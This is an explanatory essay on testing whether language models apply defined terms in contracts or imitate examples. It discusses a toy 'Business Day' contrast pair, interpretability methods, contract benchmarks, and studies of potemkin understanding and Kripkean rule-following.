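# Testing whether language models apply defined terms or imitate examples

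## What a defined term is and what applying one requires

A defined term is a word or phrase to which a document assigns its own meaning. Contracts contain many of them. Drafters usually define these terms in an opening article, capitalize them, and use them throughout in the assigned sense, which may be narrower than, wider than, or entirely different from the ordinary meaning. A reader who skips the definitions can therefore misread a clause despite knowing the ordinary meaning of every word in it.

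People now ask language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, questions about contracts. When a model gives the right answer about a clause that contains a defined term, it may have applied the definition, meaning that it gave the answer because of the definition's content and would have given a suitably different answer under a different definition. It may instead have imitated examples, continuing a pattern from solved cases in the prompt or similar contracts in its training data without using the definition. The answer alone does not show which happened, so the next step is to examine the computation that produced it. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output, has tools for this. No published study appears to have used them on a contract definition. The nearest, *When Local Definitions Are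 Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), compares models' answers with and without the definition but does not examine the models' internals.

### How contracts define terms

In *Tracing Definitions*, Kreutner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025) extracted about 458,000 definitions from 12,468 biopharmaceutical alliance contracts, or about 37 per contract. They split each definition into the definiendum (the term) and the definiens (the words that give its meaning). The verb that connects the two is also important.

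A term defined with "means" ordinarily covers only what the definition states, while a term defined with "includes" ordinarily keeps its usual meaning and gains whatever the drafter adds. The clearest account of this distinction is Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for people who write statutes, and LexisNexis' *Means in the context of the interpretation of statutes and other documents* gives the same convention for contracts. The Canadian guide illustrates widening with "'servant' includes agent" and with the Criminal Code's definition of "cattle", which takes in "any horse, mule, ass, pig, sheep or goat". A definition can also narrow a term, as in a Canadian statute where "elevator" means only a grain elevator, warehouse or mill that Parliament has declared to be for the general advantage of Canada. Some definitions both widen and narrow, as when "wages" includes every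 form of remuneration for work but does not include tips.

Some courts have departed from the convention and used the list after "includes" to limit the word before it, as Adams notes in *Including Without Limitation*. In *An Update on "Including But Not Limited To"*, Adams cites a 2002 US federal appeals court decision, *Shelby County State Bank v. Van Diest Supply Co.*, as a case where even "but not limited to" failed to keep a list open.

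Definitions that use "includes" pose another problem for testing a model. They keep the ordinary meaning, so a question about a servant in the everyday sense has the same answer whether or not the model used "servant includes agent". A definition that narrows the ordinary meaning is more useful. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, and the definition alone determines whether the distributor must also report use of a confusingly similar name outside the exhibit.

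Article 1 of the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with AstraZeneca, for the supply of a Covid-19 vaccine, contains 52 definitions and provides that the "capitalized terms" have the meanings set out there. The capitals signal to the reader that a term is defined, but the signal depends on careful drafting. The law firm Gowling WLG discusses a 2017 case, *GB Building Solutions v SFS Fire Services*, in which the contract defined "Practical Completion" but did not capitalise it consistently in later passages. Canadian federal statutes do not capitalise defined words unless the words would have capitals anyway. Even when capitals are used reliably, they indicate only that a definition exists somewhere, not what it contains.

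Many definitions in the agreement depend on others. An "Affiliate" of a Party is any Person that Controls it, that it Controls, or that is under common Control with it. "Person" covers everything from individuals to governments. "Control" has three alternative tests, one of which is ownership of fifty per cent or more of the voting securities. A company that owns exactly half of AstraZeneca's voting shares is therefore an Affiliate, although "control" ordinarily suggests a majority. A reader needs the definition of "Control" to work this out, because the entry for "Affiliate" gives no number. Other entries only refer to another section, such as "Additional Doses", which has the meaning given in Section 5.3. Kreutner and colleagues found so many entries of this kind that they removed those containing the phrase "set forth in", about one in six of their definitions, before comparing the rest.

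The European Commission's vaccine agreement with AstraZeneca became famous for the term "Best Reasonable Efforts". For AstraZeneca, the term means roughly the activities and degree of effort that a company of similar size and resources would put into developing and manufacturing a vaccine, given the urgent need to end a global pandemic but taking efficacy and safety into account. For the Commission and the member states, the term has a separate definition, based on what governments would do to support their contractor. The definitions alone create no obligations. Green (2021) writes in *What the AstraZeneca agreement actually says* that the important thing is how an operative clause uses a definition. One such clause requires AstraZeneca to use its Best Reasonable Efforts to contract with additional manufacturers that the Commission or the member states propose. To apply the definition there,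 a reader has to take its content from Article 1 and substitute it for the term in the clause.

Applying a definition can expose gaps in it. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* points out that AstraZeneca had to use Best Reasonable Efforts to deliver doses, but the definition of that term covers development and manufacture and does not mention delivery. The parties had a costly dispute over the term.

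Kreutner and colleagues argue that software could have flagged AstraZeneca's wording in advance. They compared it with 1,512 definitions of similar "efforts" terms and found that 1,346 were closer to the group than AstraZeneca's was. They call the wording "highly unusual", which seems a little strong when about one in nine of those definitions were at least as unusual. It is more striking that the term itself appears in only three contracts in their collection. By contrast, definitions of "IRS" or "EMA" are nearly identical from one contract to the next, and more than half of the contracts define "affiliate". A model that has seen thousands of contracts could answer questions about such stock terms from memory, but it could hardly do so for a meaning that the parties invented for their own contract.

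### The Business Day example

A real agreement is too complicated to serve as a first test, so a much smaller contract will do the work from here on. It has one definition and one operative rule. A notice arrives on Friday, and payment is due on the next Business Day. In one version of the contract the definition is:

Definition A: "Business Day" means any day except Sunday.

In the other it is:

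Definition B: "Business Day" means any day except Saturday.

The question is which day payment is due. The two versions are a contrast pair, meaning two prompts that differ only in the definition and therefore have different correct answers. The answer is Saturday under A and Sunday under B, whereas ordinary usage would give Monday. Both definitions use "means", so the ordinary sense of the phrase does not affect either answer.

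Definition A resembles real legal usage. Regulation Z, the main US regulation on consumer credit disclosures, gives "business day" two meanings. The general one, according to the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), is a day on which the creditor's offices are open to the public for substantially all of its business. For certain provisions, including those on a borrower's right to cancel, the term means every calendar day except Sundays and federal public holidays, so Saturday counts even if the offices are closed. The regulation refers to a separate statute for the list of holidays, so its definition changed when Juneteenth was added to that list in June 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). For this reason, the toy contract leaves out holidays. It also leaves out time zones and rules on when a notice counts as received. Definition B is invented and matches A in everything but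 the day.

### The parts of a model that the test uses

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interface that lets non-specialists experiment on a model's internals. A phrase such as "Business Day" normally takes at least two. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a series of layers, often several dozen. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

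Each layer reads a token's current vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. If x is the vector that enters a layer, a what the layer's attention part contributes and m what its other part (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) contributes, then the vector that leaves is

x′ = x + a + m.

Each layer adds a vector to a token's existing vector. This matters a great deal for testing, because several parts of the model can each push the same token's vector towards a different answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude that a layer only adds information and erases nothing. This is slightly too strong, since an added vector can cancel an earlier one, and Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite the prediction that was leading halfway through the model.

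Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For the token at hand, a head computes a query vector q. For that token and each earlier one, j, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the head copies across. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weights and the result are

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ), and r = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ,

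and the head adds r, after a further linear step, to the current token's residual stream. In the toy contract, a head working at the words "next Business Day" could in this way fetch content from the definition further up. Whether any head does so is an empirical matter.

Attention lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If the definition comes before the question, the activations over the definition's words are the same whatever the question is, so they cannot already contain its answer. If a drafter puts the definition at the end of the contract, the activations over the payment clause cannot contain the definition, and the model has to combine the two at some later token.

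MLPs work within a single token's stream. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as the main place where a model recalls what it learned in training, which would presumably include the usual meaning of "business day". Attention heads recall some learned information too, so the contract's meaning can't be assumed to come always through attention and the ordinary meaning always through MLPs.

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. Exponentiating them and dividing by their sum gives probabilities, from which it follows that

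log(p(Saturday) / p(Sunday)) = logit(Saturday) − logit(Sunday),

provided that each day's name is a single token. The difference is a handy measure of how far the model leans towards the answer that A requires and away from the one that B requires, and it registers shifts that are too small to change the printed answer.

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. The prompt often contains in-context examples, which are solved cases placed before the question. The best-understood mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. Beckmann and Queloz explain that induction heads work as well for random tokens as for "Harry Potter". An induction head can also continue a series of solved payment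 questions without using a definition.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so outsiders can record its activations and alter them during a run. Outsiders who have only a closed model's answers can run only the behavioural half of a test. The developers of closed models can also study the internals. Beckmann and Queloz report work in which Anthropic's researchers traced circuits inside their own Claude models.

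### Three requirements

To claim that a model applied the definition, in the toy contract or in a real one, is to claim three things:

1. The model represents the definition's content. Some internal state tracks which day the definition excludes.
2. That state causes the answer. If an experimenter replaces the state that goes with A by the one that goes with B, and changes nothing else, the answer changes from the one that A requires to the one that B requires.
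3. The same process works for new terms and new facts, such as a "Settlement Day" that excludes Wednesdays or a notice that arrives on a Tuesday.

Different activations on the two prompts are not enough to show that a model represents the definition. The prompts contain different words, so the activations would differ anyway, and a trace of the word "Sunday" does not show that the model represents "Sunday does not count". An internal state that responds to every capitalised term would not be enough either. Beckmann and Queloz raise the same difficulty about a well-known finding in Claude 3 Sonnet, an internal direction that becomes active when a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. This direction might represent bridges or famous landmarks in general, so the researchers also had to show that its strongest activity was reserved for this one bridge.

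A model may contain information without using it. Someone with the right background knowledge could pick out the jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation that has no variable for them, and Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who holds that reading a fact out of a network may be no more impressive. Their reply draws on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and it erred in as few as 1.7% of cases. When they changed the internal record of a disc from black to white, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, can similarly test whether a model uses a definition.

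The third requirement is needed even when a state that seems to encode the definition has been shown to change the answer. One reason is that, by the time the model has processed the question, the state may contain only the finished answer, "Saturday". Swapping it would still change the output. Changing the day the notice arrives can distinguish the two cases, because only a state that holds the definition, "any day except Sunday", should still give the right result.

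The other reason is memorisation. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Accuracy on the training examples soon reached 100% but stayed low on unseen sums, because the network had memorised the examples. It scored nearly as well on unseen sums only after about 10,000 passes through the data, by which time it had built a compact circuit that treats numbers as rotations around a circle. The network did equally well on the training examples before and after it learned to calculate, so the difference showed in its answers to unseen sums. A contract test therefore needs cases that are new in the relevant respect, and a new notice date under a stock definition may not be new enough.

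### Understanding and mixed mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz ask the broader question of whether language models understand anything. They hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature responds to the many ways of referring to a thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts, some fixed in training ("Marie Curie was a physicist") and some updated as the model runs, like the state of the Othello board. The modular-addition network gained the third kind, principled understanding, when a general procedure replaced its memorised cases.

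Answering the Business Day question requires each of these: a concept of Sunday, the temporary fact that Sunday is not a Business Day in this contract, and a procedure for stepping forward to the next day that qualifies. The temporary fact is the fragile part. Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, so keeping track of the board was useful throughout its training. A general-purpose model gets this definition once, in a prompt, and has had much more practice with the term's ordinary meaning, which can compete with it.

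The three kinds of understanding do not correspond one to one with the three requirements, however. The kinds of understanding describe how a model is organised internally, while the requirements concern which kind of organisation produced a particular answer. A model could have all three kinds of understanding and still answer a given question out of habit.

Beckmann and Queloz give good reason to take that possibility seriously. They argue that a model's mechanisms form a "motley mix" of very uneven quality, running in parallel with little central control. When one of the Claude models is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses at least two routes. Words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while his name raises the score for basketball and lowers the others. These routes work together harmlessly. The case of logical syllogisms is more worrying and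 closer to contracts. Researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, could override it. As a result, a model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd. Counting Saturday as a Business Day goes against expectation, though it isn't absurd, and a mechanism that reads a contract's definition correctly might be overridden in the same way.

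So application and imitation can both contribute to the same answer. As an invented illustration, suppose for simplicity that contributions to the logits add up. Under definition A, a mechanism that reads the definition adds 3 to the score for Saturday. Solved examples in the prompt, which happen to end in Saturday, add another 2. The ordinary meaning adds 4 to Monday. Saturday wins by 5 to 4, but Monday would win by 4 to 3 without the examples and by 4 to 2 without the definition. The right answer here therefore required both the definition and the examples. A yes or no on whether the model applied the definition would hide this, so a careful result has to state how much of the answer depended on the definition, and under what conditions.

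Whether a model meets the three requirements does not settle whether it is conscious. The test assumes that the definition is in the prompt, but in practice it often is not. When Wu and Xiao used software to select contract passages for a model to read, the selection included the relevant definition in only 29% to 44% of cases.

The test also excludes legal judgment. Lawyers reading the same definition can disagree about whether a list after "includes" is exhaustive, whether "practical completion" in lower case carries the defined meaning, or how much effort a company of AstraZeneca's size would have made in a pandemic. The toy contract has one correct answer under each definition so that such disagreements can't be mistaken for facts about the model.

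## What accuracy on contract tasks leaves undecided

Developers and researchers usually judge how well a model handles contracts by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and counting its correct answers. The main benchmarks that cover contracts do not include the same question under two different definitions, so a score on them combines answers that depend on a definition with answers that a reader experienced with contracts could have guessed.

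### Three benchmarks

CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, tests whether a model can find the passages in a contract that belong under a given label, such as "assignment" or "change of control". The usual measures, according to *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026), are precision (the share of the model's picks that are right), recall (the share of the right passages that it picked) and F1, which combines them as 2PR/(P + R). *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) summarises a 2025 evaluation in which Liu and colleagues tested a range of models on CUAD and found that proprietary models generally did better than open ones, and that size and reasoning ability helped. These results are weak evidence about whether models apply definitions, since a model can recognise an assignment clause by its typical wording without knowing who counts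 as an "Affiliate" in it.

ContractNLI comes closer to testing the use of definitions. Its contracts are non-disclosure agreements, and the model judges whether each one supports, contradicts or does not mention the same 17 statements, for example that the recipient may copy confidential information. Such contracts normally define confidential information, so at least some of these judgments should depend on a definition. The official test set has 123 contracts and 2,091 judgments. The right answer is "supports" for 968 of them, "contradicts" for 220 and "not mentioned" for 903, so a program that always answered "supports" would score 46%. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took one statement from each of 30 test contracts and put it to ten current systems twelve times. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 86.7% of its answers right. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship,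 came last with 76.4%, though its rank may be due more to the small sample than to the model's ability.

LegalBench is a collection of 162 short legal tasks, many of which rework material from CUAD and ContractNLI. Two tasks directly concern definitions. In one, the model decides whether a sentence from a US Supreme Court opinion defines a term, and in the other it names the term being defined. Both test whether a model can recognise a definition rather than use one. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's comparison of its own legal models with those of other companies, reports recent overall scores on LegalBench. It also reports scores on ContractScrub, a test of contract understanding that it lists separately from the external benchmarks.

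| Model | LegalBench | ContractScrub |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 82.3 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.4 | 51.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.7 | 36.5 |

The LegalBench totals lie within four points of each other, while the ContractScrub scores spread over almost thirty. Haiku 4.5 trails GPT 5.4 by only 1.6 points on LegalBench but by 28.9 on ContractScrub. Because a LegalBench total is an average, it largely hides the differences that ContractScrub measures, and it could also hide differences in the ability to use definitions.

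### Two models with one score

Two models can get the same score on contract questions even if only one of them applies the definitions. In an invented benchmark of 100 questions about contracts with defined terms, the definition and the ordinary meaning lead to the same answer on 80 questions and to different answers on the other 20. One model ignores the definitions. It gets 76 of the 80 right (95%), because the ordinary meaning is enough there, and 2 of the other 20 (10%), for a score of 78. A second model applies the definitions correctly 78% of the time on both kinds of question. On average, it gets 62.4 of the 80 and 15.6 of the 20 right, so it also scores 78.

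In general, let s be the share of questions on which definition and ordinary meaning agree, a the model's accuracy on those and b its accuracy on the rest. Then the score is

S = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

Even when s is known, a single score cannot determine both a and b. Changing the mix of questions would reveal the difference between the two models. On a benchmark where half the questions depended on the definition, the first model's score would drop to 52.5 and the second's would stay at 78.

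If S is greater than s, it sets a minimum for b. Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least (S − s)/(1 − s). In the example, a score of 95 would require at least 15 right answers among the 20 difficult questions, whereas a score of 78 could come with any number of them right, from none to all. But if definition and ordinary meaning agreed on 97 questions out of 100, a model could score 95 and still get the other three wrong. Neither CUAD's labels nor ContractNLI's record s, so nobody can calculate this minimum from a published score on either dataset.

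Reporting a and b separately would distinguish these two models, but only because the example stipulates how each one works. A real model that scores 78% on the 20 difficult questions might have got the required answers by copying solved examples that follow the contract's special meaning, rather than by applying the definitions.

### Similar scores on real contracts

Zhang and colleagues show that something like the invented example happens with real contracts. They tested a model on each of 30 statements in four ways: the model judged the statement alone, judged only that statement while seeing all 17, judged all 17 with that statement first, or judged all 17 with it last. They ran each version three times. For each statement, the contract and the right answer were the same in all twelve runs.

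Jev, a system that takes each statement as a multiple-choice question, got 286 of its 360 answers right, and Qwen-3.5-9B, a small language model, got 285. But Jev was right in all twelve runs on 23 statements, compared with 18 for Qwen. Jev gave the same wrong answer in all twelve runs on five statements. Qwen did so on two, and its answers varied between runs on most of the others it missed. Repeating the questions would therefore expose many of Qwen's errors but almost none of Jev's.

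Changes can also cancel out. When the other 16 statements became visible, Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of 90 answers, correcting eight and spoiling seven, even though the added statements had no bearing on the right answer. Some of these changes are random, however. The smaller Qwen-3.5-4B changed its answer on six statements in the same comparison, and its answers to all six also varied when the identical request was repeated. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control on four systems, comparing twelve identical requests with a mixture of the four versions. Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on 29 of 30 statements with identical requests but on only 23 with the mixture, even though its accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 85.3%.

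Consistent answers can still be wrong. On the remaining 93 test contracts, Jev never changed its answer on 84 statements, more than any of the three language models in that comparison, but 17 of those 84 answers were wrong. A model that ignored definitions and always used ordinary meanings would be perfectly consistent. Zhang and colleagues did not vary any definitions, so their results don't show which answers depended on one. They do show that two systems can have almost the same score and fail on different questions in different ways.

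### How much a model can answer without the contract

The first model in the invented example got most of its points from general expectations. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, measured how well such expectations predict the outcome of a contract dispute. They hid one negotiated clause in a real contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. (They call the hidden clause a "term", but it is not a defined term.) In one case, a rapper cancels a show after a fall, and readers must decide whether the booking agency keeps its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency keeps it unless the agency's own gross negligence caused the cancellation.

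Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Across three such contracts, lay readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers nearly 60%, and six language models 88% on average. Arbel and Hoffman then told the models that the contract had gone missing and gave them only its title and the dispute. Accuracy fell to 68%. The models therefore beat guessing by 63 points with the contract and by 43 without it, which fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two-thirds of the success came from general expectations about deals. But without the text, the models did just as well on two of the contracts and fell almost to chance on the rapper's contract, so the estimate depends heavily on which three contracts were tested.

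A larger test on 119 recent commercial contracts gave an average accuracy of 87%. Of these, 112 were too new to be in the training data of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Both models did as well on those 112 as on the whole set, so memory of the particular documents does not explain the result. Knowledge of the type of document explains much of it. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which follow templates, and 61% for indemnification provisions, which parties tend to negotiate.

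Arbel and Hoffman also had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal default. The six models recovered 93.6% of the clauses that followed the default and 59.8% of the clauses that reversed it. Combined with the overall average, these figures imply that about four in five clauses followed the default, about the same as in the invented example. But 59.8% is far above the 10% for the invented model that ignores definitions. A model that only recited defaults would have scored close to zero on the reversed clauses, so these models must have drawn on the rest of the contract. Arbel and Hoffman call the comparison suggestive because a model did the sorting.

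Hoffman and Arbel also rewrote the three original contracts to favour the other side, and accuracy fell to 60%. It is unclear which answers they counted as correct. Hoffman writes in *Contract MadLibs*, a short account of the study, that the models changed their predictions to incorrect ones, which suggests that he and Arbel still counted the original answer as right. If so, 60% is how often the models kept an answer that the new text no longer favoured. The paper, however, treats the 60% as an estimate of accuracy on unusual deals, which makes sense only if the right answer had changed with the contract. A test with contrast pairs has to state the right answer for each version, because otherwise the same percentage can count as a success or a failure.

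Another result shows that models can predict the right outcome while misunderstanding the clause behind it. In a dispute over surplus bottles, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge the buyer either current market prices or the cost of materials and storage. In 84 runs the models correctly predicted that the buyer had to pay. When Arbel and Hoffman asked at what price, none of the 84 answers was right, and 81 gave the contract price, probably because the contract's first section lists prices.

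The models had to predict the clause because it was missing, whereas the text normally includes a defined term's meaning. So none of this shows that models guess at a definition when they could read it. Withholding a definition, as Wu and Xiao did, is a more direct comparison.

### Altered contracts and contrary instructions

Another way to test whether a model has read a contract closely is to put a mistake in it. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, produced over 7,500 altered contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI. A language model wrote the alterations and a second automated step filtered them. Three specialists in language processing then reviewed a quarter of the alterations and accepted 98.6% of those as real contradictions. One of the five types of alteration is "misaligned terminology", which includes the inconsistent use of a contract's own defined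 terms.

In the simplest task, the model answers yes or no to whether a document contains any discrepancy. On altered terminology in the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 of the four models, 63.4, with 91.4% recall, 48.6% precision and 47.7% accuracy. These numbers imply that about half of the documents had been altered. A program that always answered yes would then have 100% recall, about 50% precision and accuracy, and an F1 of about 67, which is higher than Gemini's.

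Counting every yes about an unaltered document as an error is slightly unfair to the model. Real contracts contain slips, like the inconsistent capitals in the "Practical Completion" case, so a yes may sometimes be correct. The models tested are also old, and CLAUSE is better evidence about scoring than about what current models can do. If recall had been the only figure reported, a strong tendency to say yes would have looked like attention to defined terms.

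*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tests whether a high score shows that a model followed its instructions. Qwen models of different sizes were given ordinary tasks in two versions, one with the normal instruction and one with an instruction that conflicts with it. The conflicting instruction was to choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. The prompts were otherwise the same, and both versions were scored against the original right answers. A model that correctly classifies 90% of reviews as positive or negative would score 10% if it obeyed the instruction to reverse its answers. If it ignored that instruction, it would still score 90% and look competent.

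The small models showed this pattern, remaining competent while routinely ignoring the contrary instruction. Larger models showed a clear gap between the two versions, though the gap varied by task. A definition that departs from ordinary usage resembles the instruction to double the answer, because it changes the right answer predictably and leaves the rest of the task alone. The instruction to choose a wrong option is a poorer comparison, because a model trained to be helpful may resist giving false answers but would not resist an odd definition. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) is closer to contracts because it tests models on redefined operations, though in digital logic. It calls a return to the learned meaning "semantic override".

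### Correct definitions and failed use

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that correctly stating a term's definition shows that a person has the concept, but does not show that a language model does.

Mancoridis and colleagues start with why exams work for people. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all haikus wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, a model may answer the whole keystone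 correctly while its f still differs from f*. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the proportion of further questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly. This rate was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both generating and editing them. In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

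Classification is a yes-or-no task, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. The first rate, 0.55, therefore means that the models were wrong 27.5% of the time. This is poor for a model that has just recited the definition, but better than one would expect from a model with no grasp of the concept.

The potemkin rate also does not separate a missing concept from ordinary error. A model that has exactly the right concept of a haiku but makes a random slip, perhaps in counting syllables, on 27.5% of questions would have a potemkin rate of 0.55. So would a model with a false concept that misclassifies the same 27.5% of poems every time. The formal definition does not distinguish the two, because a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*. It also assumes that a model has one fixed f, which is doubtful when the model's answer to the same question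 can change from run to run.

People who understand a concept also make mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tests, which would have shown how many. Instead, they rely on examples of failures that, in their judgment, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of these examples are persuasive, but they don't establish what share of the 27.5% consists of such failures.

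Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. One correct definition may be too little evidence that a model understands a concept, so in a further analysis they also required several correct classifications. Models that met this stricter requirement were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But ten out of ten is a severe standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 60% of the time.

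Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether its own output was an example. The incoherence score, which is also doubled, averaged 0.22, so the two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. A conflict shows that the model did not apply the same standard in both steps, but the error could be in either one. An automated version of the test, in which a model grades its own answers to new questions, has the same problem. The researchers describe the resulting rate of 0.62 as a lower bound, arguing that any disagreement must reveal a misunderstanding somewhere. That holds only if a model that understands the concept never grades wrongly for another reason.

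Repeating a question or changing its details would help to distinguish slips from a false concept. Slips should vary between trials, whereas a false concept should produce the same errors again. Zhang and colleagues used twelve runs to separate persistent from changing errors in this way.

Accuracy can overstate or understate how often models find the intended idea. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models the puzzles of ConceptARC, in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models also had to state the rule in words. With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73.0% that people solved from images, but the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often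 than people's did. In one puzzle, the right answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent colours, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second, which happened to be right. When the models received images, none solved more than 29.2% of the puzzles, although a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea.

The stated rule matched the model's output in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined. The stated rule is therefore useful evidence, but an answer can match a rule the model didn't use.

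The potemkin results, which come from models dating from 2024 and early 2025, therefore don't justify the conclusion that models have no understanding. Despite these objections, they still support the narrower conclusion that stating a definition correctly is weak evidence of using it. This also applies to contracts, although the models in the potemkin study had to recall definitions from training, while a model reading a contract can copy the definition from its prompt. A model that correctly defines "Business Day" as "any day except Sunday" has shown that it can find and repeat the contract's words, but it may not use that definition to work out the payment date.

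### Many rules fit the same answers

Suppose a model is asked a hundred questions under Definition A, all about notices that arrive on a Friday, and answers "Saturday" every time. Its answers fit the rule "the next day that is not a Sunday", but they also fit "the day after the notice", which has nothing to do with the definition. For a notice that arrives on a Saturday, the first rule gives Monday and the second gives Sunday, so an answer of "Monday" rules out the second. The model's answers would still fit a rule that skips Sundays only in contracts shorter than fifty pages, or only before 2040. More questions would rule out more of these alternatives, but some would always remain.

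The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a sceptical argument of this kind from Wittgenstein, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Kripke's example is addition. Imagine someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more and now works out 68 plus 57. She says 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she has always meant addition and not "quus", where

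x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both readings, so her past answers don't rule out the second, under which she should now answer 5.

One reply is that she has a disposition to add, which covers new cases as well as old ones. Barman and colleagues answer that the sceptic can ask how anyone knows the disposition is to add and not to quadd. Another reply is that a model's architecture may favour the right rule. They accept that one can program a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to carry out any computable procedure, but this does not show that a trained one has learned the procedure in question. Kripke's own solution is that a community settles which answers are right by correcting its members. Barman and colleagues point out that a model on a benchmark is tested only against a fixed record of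 past judgments.

Kripke's sceptic doubts whether anything makes 125 the *correct* answer. That part of the problem is less pressing for contracts, because the definition sets the standard of correctness from outside the model, and lawyers and courts correct how it is applied when its wording is in doubt. But a finite number of correct answers still does not show which rule the model follows, so it does not show what the model will do next.

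This made a practical difference in experiments by Barman and colleagues. They paired 214 school mathematics problems with variants that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. The models solved the variants directly and, in a separate test, wrote a general formula for the original problem and applied it to the variant. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equal at solving problems directly, with 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5%, even though the required formulas were the same. It had the right formula for 191 of these problems but solved only 90 of those.

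The last result is open to the same doubt as the potemkin rate, because large numbers make arithmetic harder and someone who fully understands a formula can still get the multiplication wrong. Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a model used a rule in its prompt. They gave models a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked for every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 cases. It presumably got most of the other correct answers by a more familiar method, much as a model might reach the right payment date without using the contract's definition.

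Looking inside the model gives an experimenter evidence that further answers cannot. Suppose the experimenter finds an internal state that tracks which day the definition excludes, and changing this state from Sunday to Saturday changes the payment date accordingly. The rule "the day after the notice" cannot explain that change, because it doesn't depend on an excluded day. More contrived rules also become less plausible. A model that skips Sundays only before 2040 must somewhere respond to the contract's date, and the experimenter can look for that response. Similarly, when researchers discovered that the modular-addition network treated numbers as rotations, they had a reason to expect right answers on sums they had not tried.

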